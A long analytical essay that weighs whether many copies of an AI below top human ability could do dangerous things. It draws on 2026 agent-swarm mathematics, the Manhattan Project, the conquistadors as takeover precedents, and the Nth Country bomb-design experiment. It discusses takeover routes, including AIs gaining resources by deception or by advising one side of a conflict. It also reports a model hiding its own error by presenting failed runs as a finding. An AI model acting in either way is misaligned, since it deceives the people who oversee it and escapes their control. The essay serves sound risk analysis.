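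The models in the early experiments probably had little training in teamwork. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to reach goals together. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said this kind of training is very difficult. People usually designed a strict hierarchy for older systems, whereas the newer agents choose a structure to suit the task. The performance of four-agent teams in 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to how teams of thousands perform in late 2026.

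### Large projects

Wilson Lin of the coding company Cursor describes some of the largest software projects by AI agents in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (2026). After an earlier swarm had built a web browser, Cursor had old and new versions of its swarm build the database program SQLite from scratch. The new version coordinated its agents better and produced work of similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Much of the extra cost of having agents work as a team is therefore avoidable. However, SQLite's public code was probably in the models' training data, and rebuilding a well-known program is easier than designing something new.

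Smaller projects give a better idea of how much people still do. In *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window*, Zehentleitner (2026) describes building an application in 78 hours with seven agents, which took separate jobs such as the user interface, accounts and coordination. The developer's own work took 20 to 24 hours, or about three working days. In June 2026, six engineers at the warehouse technology company Element Logic spent four days rebuilding the core of its platform almost entirely through parallel agents. Automatic checks by AI replaced most human review, according to Software Architecture Gathering's *Six Engineers, Three Days, a Working Platform* (2026). By the end of the week the system worked in a simulator rather than a real warehouse. Its readiness for real use was still unclear, and the team had accepted weaknesses in the design to save time. In both projects people decided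 what to build, and neither project tested how far a single agent would have got in the same time.

The best-documented large project took place in August 2026, when a team of agents running Anthropic's model Claude rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents took about eleven days and produced 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of code. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

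The agents shared a list of theorems that showed which ones depended on which, so many agents could work on different parts at once. Lean automatically accepted or rejected each proof, but it could not determine in advance whether a theorem was worth trying to prove. Other agents therefore usually checked that each statement was true before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones. On the third day, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's reasoning, and the second agent agreed and dropped its planned approach. Copies of the same model evidently don't always make the same mistake at the same time, so they may be able to check one another's work.

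The agents also worked faster than they expected. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening.

The task was almost ideal for a large number of AI agents because it consisted of tens of thousands of pieces, each with a reliable test, and mathematicians had already worked out the overall argument. The project is good evidence that copies of an AI can combine their work on a very large scale when a task has these features. It is much weaker evidence that they could have found Wiles's argument themselves.

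Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reports that the next version of the model, Fable 5.2, produced a machine-checkable proof of the theorem in 30 hours, about a ninth of the time the previous version took. A better model, more agents or better organisation could explain the difference.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that most of them came with a single prompt. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the results include a proof of the Unique Games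 Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s.

It would be easy to take this as a triumph of numbers, but most results came from the same procedure and used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time each. If the failed attempts took as long, working through all 4,000 problems one after another would have taken about 12,000 hours, or 16 months. Running many copies at once saved most of that time. It also explains why there were hundreds of results. It does not explain how the model could solve any one of the problems, which depended mainly on the quality of the model itself. (It is unclear whether the three hours went on one line of reasoning or on several attempts side by side.)

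OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is better evidence that using many agents helps. Understanding AI reports that 10,000 agents worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few days, and according to the introduction to Naam's essay, many people credit the Navier–Stokes solution to a large swarm. If the agents worked without a break for three days, they did a combined 82 years of work.

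But according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the model behind the October manuscripts was also linked to the Navier–Stokes result, so a single copy was already an exceptional mathematician. The swarm's success would be strong evidence for premise 3 if one copy had failed at the same problem after using as much computing as all 10,000 copies did together. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

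Anthropic has published much more about how its agents worked on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026 Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt it. Anthropic says he mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going". Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it improved a bound concerning the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about, from 41.6 to 67.2.

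One copy of Claude coordinated the others in a 54-hour session and did almost no mathematics itself. According to Anthropic, it wrote instructions for the other copies, each of which saw only its own instructions and the files it had to read. The instructions usually named a test case for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false. Any argument that also seemed to prove the hypothesis for that case had to contain a mistake. According to MindStudio, there were 60 of these sub-agents, and about 650 approaches failed before one worked. Other copies then searched for counterexamples, looked through 54 papers to check that the result was new, and proved it again from scratch.

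This success seems to have come from making many attempts and checking each one well. But the amount of work was small for 60 agents. Anthropic says Claude produced 31 million tokens in two sessions. Even if all of them came from the 54-hour session, that is about 160 tokens a second, roughly what three copies of Fable 5.1 can write without a break. At any given moment, most of the 60 agents must have been finished, waiting or not yet started. One copy writing 60 tokens a second could have written the same amount in six days, so using many copies saved less than four days of writing.

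Dividing the work may also have helped because current models can process only about a million tokens at once, too few for a single copy to hold the whole search. Each new sub-agent could start on an idea without hundreds of failed attempts filling its context. One copy with good notes might have done as well, but it would have had to repeatedly clear earlier work from its context.

Scientific American wrote at the time that the Riemann hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. Three months later Levent Alpöge, one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who had examined the August result, released a proof found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

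Unlike Sumner, Alpöge is an expert and guided the approach, though Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". That suggests the model's quality mattered a lot, at least near the end. It is unclear how many copies took part, how long they ran or whether one copy could have finished the proof alone. The proof's length doesn't help answer these questions, because a version of 76,000 lines appeared five days later, which means more than 99% of the original lines were unnecessary.

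### Where the same models fall short

Models that can do research mathematics still fail at ordinary office work. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics, researching data centres and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task and no human help.

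The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, where 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that a manager would have rejected or returned all of their work. In one experiment, Astra set the token limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style but designed a chart with too much information to read easily.

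Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that the successors of these two models still fell short in November. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and the October models worked alone with a single attempt each. A second copy might have noticed that the token limit was too low, but a hundred copies with the same taste seem less likely to have produced a cleaner chart.

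PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* describes a test of job tasks that gives some idea of what extra computing can do. One set-up used $630 of computing and 763 million tokens but succeeded only 2.9% of the time. That is about 25 times as many tokens as Claude wrote for its August result on the zeta function, although the 763 million may include text that the models reread. In June, the best model on a separate set of 91 office tasks fully solved only 3% of them, according to The Decoder. The stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several documents.

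OpenAI's records of its own research show the same unevenness. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models. They completed 46% of the assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, so the gaps may not last long. Epoch AI had to drop a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

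Economic studies of programming also suggest that AI speeds up some parts of a job much more than others. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. If AI made coding 2.8 times faster and left everything else unchanged, a 30% increase in releases would imply, by Amdahl's law, that coding had been a little over a third of the work. The rest might include deciding what to build, testing it and getting people to agree on it.

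AI agents can evidently produce a great deal of acceptable code, but it is harder to turn that code into something that more people want to use. Poor code is not necessarily the reason. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

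Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that many tests exaggerate what AI can do because they favour tasks that a computer can mark. This criticism applies less to formal mathematics, since a proof that the Lean proof checker accepts is correct however well the model does office work. But large numbers of copies also work best on the tasks that are easiest to mark, so the most impressive results probably overstate what a team could do elsewhere.

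### Too uneven for one scale

Writers who use the newest AI models have trouble describing how intelligent the models are. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, says Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says GPT-6.2 Astra has very high intelligence but very low wisdom, in that it can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

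These models still count as less intelligent than the smartest humans because they lack the judgement of a good employee. But a system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis has more than ordinary mathematical ability, so what 10,000 copies of it achieve does not show what 10,000 ordinary mathematicians could do. The mathematical results of 2026 are therefore strong evidence that an AI with serious weaknesses can do extraordinary things, but only weak evidence that a large number of copies can make up for a lack of ability.

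The finance tests of Kim and colleagues are far less impressive but more relevant to premise 3. The same models did much better in teams than alone, with roughly the same amount of reasoning. But the tasks were those of an entry-level analyst, and the best teams still failed more than a third of them. The tests showed that a team can outperform its own members, but not that it can match the best humans.

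The danger from a large group of such AIs depends on which abilities a plan needs. If the hardest part is a technical problem with a reliable test, today's models may be better at it than any person, and extra copies will probably help. But if the plan depends on noticing that an experiment has gone wrong for a silly reason, as Astra failed to do at Epoch AI, the copies may quickly reach the wrong conclusion.

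## What the Manhattan Project shows

The Manhattan Project is the usual example for premise 4, which is about what groups of human-level minds have achieved. People who use it argue roughly that a small group of capable people, with only human intelligence, took just a few years to make a weapon that changed the world, so a large and fast group of human-level AIs could presumably do something similar.

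*A case for AI safety*, an introduction for newcomers, makes a more dramatic comparison, likening superintelligent AI to "the entire team of geniuses from the Manhattan Project, working at 1000x speed". But an argument about AIs less intelligent than the smartest humans can't assume a team of geniuses. How much the project supports that argument depends on who did the work and what else they needed.

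### From fission to the bomb

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, which releases energy. The philosopher Toby Ord describes the early research in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret, but after news of fission spread in January 1939, three other physicists independently saw within about a week that one might be possible.

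Governments were much slower. In August 1939 Szilard drafted a letter about the danger, which Albert Einstein signed and sent to President Roosevelt. For the next three years, a badly run committee with little money was in charge of the American programme. In Britain, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote a secret memorandum in 1940 explaining that a bomb might be small enough to be practical. The British government's research led to the MAUD report of 1941, and Britain sent the Americans a copy. Lyman Briggs, the head of the American committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results, and they pressed the case in Washington.

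Roosevelt approved a serious effort in October 1941, and General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942. The project tested a bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan the next month. By Ord's count, 6.5 years passed between the discovery of fission and a working bomb, but the government spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years as in the previous three.

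### The workforce and the cost

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used a once-secret personnel report to count the workers. The project employed 125,310 people at its peak in 1944. Because many workers quit or lost their jobs and were replaced, Wellerstein thinks about half a million people worked on it before the end of the war. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the project's plant, payroll and labour force with those of the American car industry.

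Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, accounts for very little of the employment on Wellerstein's chart, with a couple of thousand people at most. Ord cites a higher estimate, that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists took part across the country and a third to a half of them, or 2,000 to 5,000, worked at Los Alamos. The two figures are compatible because the chart shows contractors' employees at any one time and excludes military staff, while the estimate covers everyone who was involved at some point. Either way, scientists were a small minority of the workforce.

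The project cost about $2 billion. Some sources give this as almost 1% of US gross domestic product (GDP), while others give about half a percent because they count only the peak year. Spending peaked in 1944 at $939 million, or about 0.4% of that year's GDP. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) also gives 0.4%, and *Manhattan Project*, a passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten, rounds it up to about 0.5%.

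The higher figures divide several years' spending by one year's output. Ord counts $1.83 billion up to August 1945, which is 0.75% of GDP in 1944. Counting up to the end of 1946 raises the cost to $2.2 billion, or 0.9%. The computer scientist Boaz Barak's "almost 1 percent", in Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), is a figure of this kind. The United States never spent 1% of its output on the bomb in any single year. (Ord's report also mentions peak spending of a two-thousandth of GDP, which must be a slip, since 0.4% is one part in 250.)

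The project's cost was modest by the standards of the war. It equalled nine days of American military spending, and the armed forces spent nearly three times as much on clothing. The B-29, the bomber used to drop the bombs, cost about $3 billion to develop and produce, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club, a veterans' history organisation.

### Whether the group was small

The group was small only if we exclude nearly everyone who worked on the project. Ord estimates that the work took around 220,000 person-years, about two thirds of them in construction. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the main plants separated the kind of uranium a bomb needs from the much more common kind, accounted for 60% of the spending. Hanford in Washington State, which produced plutonium, accounted for 20%. Los Alamos accounted for 4%, and all the scientific work, theoretical and practical, cost only 8%.

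Cost is a poor measure of how much the scientists mattered, because their salaries were low compared with the price of a factory. Ord therefore divides the work into "insight", the sudden progress that very talented people can make, and "grind", the steady progress that money and less skilled labour can produce. The government could hire more builders, but it would have struggled to find many more elite scientists before the war ended.

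A few thousand scientists designed the bomb, but they could not have made it without the other 120,000 people who worked on the project. Numerous copies of an AI would greatly increase the supply of thinking, which was scarce in 1943. They would still need robots or human workers to pour concrete or run a plant.

### How gifted its members were

The scientists were also exceptional. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Joseph Martin and Marta Halina describe how physicists and mathematicians fled central Europe in the 1930s and joined a strong new generation in American universities. The war then allowed the government to put almost all the most relevant talent to work on the bomb. They call this a historically unusual concentration of expertise. Ord thinks the plutonium bomb probably would not have been ready in time without the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist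 Edward Teller and the chemist George Kistiakowsky.

The Manhattan Project is good evidence that human-level intelligence is enough to produce a world-changing weapon, but much weaker evidence that intelligence below the best human level is enough. A hundred thousand copies of a competent engineer would include no one as capable as John von Neumann, who worked on the project. Barak thinks people overrate the importance of intelligence, but he writes that the project hit many unexpected obstacles and needed brilliant ideas to overcome them. He attributes its success partly to so many talented people exchanging ideas in one place.

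However, Ord judged that the three experts were needed for the bomb to be ready "in time", meaning before the war ended. Without them, the work might have taken a few more years rather than failed. An AI project with no deadline could still succeed despite such a delay, and a fast AI might make the delay very short.

Second, Martin and Halina argue that physicists had done the hard science before the project began. By 1942 it could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, and most of what remained was engineering with a clear goal. The project therefore took less original thought than its reputation suggests, and was more like the work that many competent copies might do. But the bomb also took much longer than "a few years" if we count the earlier physics. If the copies had to discover the equivalent of nuclear physics first, we could learn little from the analogy about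 how they would do.

The project's two bombs offer the best evidence that effort can replace insight. The uranium bomb was conceptually simple, but it needed an extraordinary amount of money and low-skilled labour. The plutonium bomb was much harder to design. According to Ord, the uranium route cost about three times as much, but the project finished the first bomb of each type within three days of the other. A group short of insight could have chosen the uranium route alone and still had a bomb by August 1945. However, this route replaced insight with a vast amount of physical labour, not with more ordinary scientists. Copies of an AI might do the work of those scientists, but they don't supply physical labour.

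### What happened in other countries

All five major powers in the war had some kind of nuclear programme, so Ord treats the history as something of a natural experiment. Several had excellent scientists and still did not come close to building a bomb.

Germany is the clearest case, because Werner Heisenberg and other brilliant physicists had stayed there. According to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay about mistaken arms races, the Nazi leadership decided against a full programme in June 1942. Its advisers expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed its materials and workers for other weapons. Heisenberg also could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

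Able people in these programmes also made mistakes that nobody around them caught. British and German scientists both mismeasured the quality of graphite, a possible reactor material, and gave up on it. The Americans later told the British about their error, but the Germans never discovered theirs. The Americans spent two years on a basic idea for a bomb that could not have worked, until the British explained the problem and its solution. The British and American mistakes were each found by a separate group with its own assumptions. Copies of one model tend to share assumptions, so they might fail to catch each other's mistakes, as the German scientists did.

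The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Its programme was no smaller than the American one, using about 600,000 people by an estimate that Wellerstein cites. It also had detailed information from spies at Los Alamos. According to Barak, the historian Richard Rhodes thinks a few specific details from the spies probably saved about two years. After Hiroshima, the Soviet government also knew that a bomb was possible, so it could spend heavily without fearing that the money would be wasted.

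AIs that fall short of the best scientists are more likely to succeed at repeating what others have already done than at original research. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* argues that AI could be dangerous even if it made no radical scientific discoveries and designed only weapons that today's engineers would find familiar. If that is right, the Soviet programme is a closer precedent than the American one. But the Soviet programme still depended on very good physicists and the resources of a large state, so small groups with neither are a better test of the minimum skill and resources needed.

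### What the government supplied

The government gave the scientists almost anything they asked for. The project's final cost was 15 times the first estimate of about $148 million. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting the sites. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the project effectively unlimited funding while remaining "completely in the dark" about it. When the project could not get enough copper, the Treasury lent it 15,000 tons of silver.

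Barak is struck by how far officials trusted the scientists. The government approved the project mainly on the basis of pen-and-paper calculations, before anyone had produced a chain reaction or shown that plants could make enough material for a bomb. A group of AIs would need to win similar trust or obtain resources through theft or deception. A good argument might not be enough. Szilard and Einstein had one in 1939, but the American programme spent only about $15 million over the next three years.

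Money is probably easier to find now. Martin and Halina thought that only a wealthy state, probably one at war, could devote so much to one technical project. (They were criticising a different analogy, in which AI is what a crash programme builds rather than its staff.) They put the cost of the bomb at about $30 billion in today's money, but Anthropic alone now spends more than that on computing and infrastructure every year. However, a company can't requisition land, exempt its workers from military service or stop newspapers from reporting on its factories.

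Even the US government could not keep the project secret from other governments. Soviet physicists guessed in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb because well-known names had disappeared from the scientific journals. The Soviets hid their own programme less well. Ord writes that the physicist Anatoli Alexandrov got lost on his first visit to the Moscow laboratory and asked some children for directions. One of them told him it was over the fence, where they were making the atomic bomb. A secret AI project that needed anything like Oak Ridge would be as hard to hide, and it would have no army to guard the site.

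But a slower project could be much smaller. Barak argues that most of the money was spent on speed. When the managers had several possible approaches, they tried all of them at once in case some failed, and when they could save either money or time, they saved time. After the war, many countries built bombs, or came close to being able to, at much lower cost. AIs that could wait a decade might therefore need far fewer resources than $2 billion bought in 1945, though they would have to avoid detection for that long.

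### Barak and the falling IQ

Yudkowsky likes to say that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Barak thinks this is wrong in several ways. He says it "fetishizes intelligence", when people have been destroying large parts of the world since Genghis Khan. The Manhattan Project needed highly intelligent scientists, but they were only one part of it, and they succeeded for reasons besides intelligence. Robert Oppenheimer was a good director of Los Alamos partly because he paid attention to his scientists' feelings, such as by making time for a weekly meeting with Teller.

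Barak also points out that the most intelligent people did not cause the most destruction. Oppenheimer and his colleagues built the bomb, but President Truman decided to use it, and Hitler and Stalin killed far more people without one. His other objection is that technology also helps defenders, so it is unclear whether progress makes the world more or less dangerous overall.

Readers had raised similar objections when the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted the remark on his blog, Schneier on Security (2015). One said he could probably learn enough from the internet to build a nuclear bomb, despite a weak understanding of the physics, but would never get the materials. Another replied that specialisation might make the builder's IQ matter less, since an ordinary person can pay experts for each part. On that view, success depends on how much money and talent someone can assemble, and on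 whether any of the experts will turn on them.

A human organiser who wants to do something monstrous has to find a hundred specialists and keep all of them loyal or ignorant. Copies of one AI model could supply the specialists cheaply. If the first copy agrees to help, the others may well agree too, although if it refuses, most of the others probably will as well.

One reader of Barak's essay defended the substance of Yudkowsky's remark by restating it without IQ. The reader asked whether Barak would still object if the claim were that the chance of a randomly chosen person being able to destroy the world, if they wanted to, doubles every eighteen months. Another reader thought that Yudkowsky surely knew about Genghis Khan. Neither reply addresses Barak's point about defence, but the first does seem to answer the complaint about fetishising intelligence. The remark is mainly about technology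 making destruction easier, and IQ is just a vivid way to express it.

Barak's own essay supports that version. He argues that the cost of a given advance falls exponentially, so over time the advance goes from impossible to inevitable. If so, the same is presumably true of dangerous technology, and each year it will take less money and talent to repeat what the Manhattan Project did. He also writes that people will apparently build any weapon that can be built. A reader objected that states have chosen not to build several, including various biological weapons and nuclear bombs larger than any they have made.

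No one has measured the rate in Yudkowsky's remark, but a made-up example shows why even a slow fall in the minimum IQ could matter. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If the minimum were 160, about 250,000 people in a world of 8 billion would reach it. After 22 years at Yudkowsky's rate, the minimum would be about 145, and nearly 11 million people would reach it. The change could be more abrupt for AI, because once one model reached the minimum, every copy of it would too, and anyone with enough chips could have as many copies as they liked.

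If Barak is right that the worst destroyers in history were not geniuses, an AI may not need to be one to cause a catastrophe. But Truman and Stalin did their damage through armies, factories and the obedience of millions of people, which more copies of an AI would not directly provide.

### The same thinking done by copies

A rough calculation can separate the part of the project that fast AI copies could speed up from the part they could not. Suppose that 5,000 scientists worked at Los Alamos for three years each, for a total of 15,000 scientist-years. This is a deliberate overestimate, since the laboratory opened only in 1943 and many people arrived later. At ten hours a day, six days a week, a scientist works about 3,000 hours a year, which brings the total to 45 million hours.

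Suppose that 10,000 copies, each as able as those scientists, work around the clock at 10 times human speed. They would do 100,000 hours of human thinking every hour and finish the same work in about 19 days. A large AI developer could already run far more than 10,000 copies, and the best services now on sale reach this speed on some whole tasks.

But this assumes that the work divides perfectly, and some of it must have depended on earlier results. If one chain of reasoning took a scientist the full three years, a copy running at ten times the speed would need 38 days to repeat it, however many others were helping. The table gives both times for this speed and for the higher speeds assumed in two of the sources.

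| Speed multiple | 15,000 scientist-years shared among 10,000 copies | Three years of one scientist's thinking, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 days | 38 days |
| 100 (Nintil) | 45 hours | 90 hours |
| 1,000 (*A case for AI safety*) | 4.5 hours | 9 hours |

Even at the lowest speed, the thinking takes a little over five weeks instead of three years. These times are too short because they count all the scientists' work as thinking. Much of it was experimental, and a measurement or a test explosion takes as long for an AI as for anyone else. The times also depend on each copy being as good as the scientist it replaces. If the copies are merely competent, nobody can say how long they would need for the parts that depended on von Neumann, or whether they could do them at all.

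Most of the other work would take as long as before. Even if 10,000 scientists around the country had each worked for three years, they would account for only 30,000 of the project's 220,000 person-years. The rest went mainly into building and running the plants. Wellerstein's chart shows that construction at Oak Ridge and Hanford took about a year to reach full strength, and the plants then had to run long enough to produce material for the bombs. If thinking held up the project for one of its three years and the plants for the other two, by Amdahl's law even instant thinking would have saved only one year.

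Faster thinking would not have helped much between 1939 and 1942 either. A team of AIs might have written the MAUD report in an afternoon, but Briggs could still have filed it away.

Better planning might have avoided some of the construction, though. According to Ord, people on the project realised only very late in the war that its methods of enriching uranium were much more efficient when used in sequence. The Americans, British and Soviets all gave up on another method, which small teams got working after the war and which proved about 50 times as efficient as the rest. The changes that made it practical were relatively minor and used existing engineering techniques. Ord thinks the wartime teams had settled on a basic design too quickly and tried only small adjustments.

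Enrichment accounted for about 60% of the budget, so finding that method in 1942 could have made the project much smaller. Ten thousand copies of a competent AI might well have found it in a few weeks, since finding it seems to have required patience and a willingness to reconsider the design more than genius. They would still have had to build prototypes to find out whether it worked.

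## Other historical cases of small groups and mass harm

The Manhattan Project was a single success backed by a rich government, so it can't show how often small groups fail or how well they do without such support. Other cases are better evidence on both questions, though they don't all support the same conclusion.

### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. Two years later he captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro approached the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 soldiers, captured him in an ambush and then took control of an even larger empire. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), Daniel Kokotajlo treats these conquests as precedents for an AI takeover. His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal,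 usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

Kokotajlo argued against the idea that an AI could take over only if it were stronger than the rest of the world combined. The Spaniards had a tiny share of the world's resources and knew very little about the places they invaded. They also fought one another, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Their weapons were better than their enemies', but not overwhelmingly so. Cortés had only 13 muskets, and most of his men carried nothing more advanced than swords, pikes and knives, according to *The Conquest of the Mainland*, a set of University of Warwick lecture notes. Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards' other advantage was skill in strategy and diplomacy, gained from earlier conquests.

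In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave later that year, Kokotajlo says that conquest can start small. Each victory brings new allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to defeat everyone at once.

If this is right, a group can take over an empire without being more intelligent than the people it conquers. But the conquistadors were few and thought no faster than anyone else, so their success isn't evidence about what large numbers or faster thinking can do.

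Many historians would also dispute that a small force won. About 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors made the final assault on Tenochtitlan against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders, according to the figures in Kokotajlo's essay. The Spaniards were about 1% of their own side, and the two armies may have been of similar size. Kokotajlo's claim that such a force can take over a region 10,000 times its size compares 500 soldiers with several million civilians.

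The archaeologist David Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, writes that the Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire would have been impossible without native allies. The most important were from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. It gave Cortés warriors, food and a place to retreat to. Its leaders had their own reasons for fighting and expected the victors to demand tribute, as was usual in the region, rather than rule directly. According to Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, local people saw the war as a native civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight books on the period and calls it a "misleading question" to ask how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires.

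The conquests are therefore better precedents for a small group that joins an existing conflict, makes itself useful to one side and ends up in charge. Kokotajlo accepts much of this and suggests picturing a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the advisers turn out to be the real rulers. An AI without such allies would be in a very different position from Cortés.

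### Disease and other advantages

In the comments on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett argued that the Spanish won mainly because of disease, to which they were largely immune. The timing partly supports this. The Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan in June 1520 and killed about half of them. Smallpox then struck the city for seventy days and killed the new emperor, and the Spaniards took the city in August 1521. In Peru, smallpox arrived before Pizarro and killed the emperor and his heir, which led to a civil war between two of the emperor's other sons.

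Kokotajlo replied that the disease also killed the Spaniards' local allies, that Albuquerque had no such help, and that the Spaniards would have been vastly outnumbered even if 90% of the population had died. Barnett thought that a society with such losses would hardly be a civilisation any more, because its chain of command would have collapsed. He also thought Albuquerque's success was less remarkable because it mostly involved taking trading ports. Kokotajlo added a caveat that small forces can make such conquests at least "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three books on the subject.

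Cortés was defeated by the Aztecs before the smallpox epidemic and conquered them after it. This doesn't prove that disease decided the war, because he also gathered many more allies in between. But neither the Aztec nor the Inca empire was in a normal state when it fell.

The way the empires were organised also helped the invaders. The historian J. H. Elliott, quoted in the University of Warwick notes, argues that they fell relatively easily because they depended on a single ruler. The Spaniards could capture that ruler and then use the existing system for collecting tribute. Smaller and less organised peoples held out for longer. Capturing Atahualpa helped the Spaniards take Peru, but capturing any one person today could not help an attacker take over the world in the same way.

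Some historians give technology more weight than Kokotajlo does. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), Camilla Townsend argues that technology was decisive, counting ships, navigation and printing as well as weapons. She adds that the technological gap arose because Eurasia had had suitable crops, and therefore settled farming, for much longer, and that it had nothing to do with intelligence. On this account the conquerors still won without superior intelligence, but their victories are a poorer guide to AI. The Spaniards brought their technology with them, whereas an AI would start with the same technology as its opponents and would have to invent or acquire something better. Kokotajlo thinks better software, such as programs for piloting drones or producing propaganda, might be enough.

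### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, began testing whether a few capable physicists could design an atomic bomb from published sources alone. It chose recent PhDs with little or no experience of nuclear physics, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

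The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified American documents, describes how the laboratory kept the test fair. The physicists could use computers and a library but had to avoid all secret material. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, in case someone's surprised expression gave them a hint.

They completed their design in late 1966, after about three person-years of work. The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could design a credible weapon. Dobson recalled that James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told them their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", similar in scale to the one at Hiroshima. They could have finished much sooner with a simpler design, but chose a harder one partly because it was a more interesting problem.

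Los Alamos had needed von Neumann and Teller to finish its work in time. Twenty years later, two or three new graduates were enough, because they knew that a bomb was possible and could read the research published since 1945. The experiment is good evidence that repeating an invention takes much less ability than making it the first time. It also gives some support to the idea that copies of an AI could replace the thinkers. The work took three person-years, or about 6,000 hours. A single AI copy of equal ability, working around the clock at 10 times human speed, would finish it in 25 days.

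However, Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done the same. He put these three graduates in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

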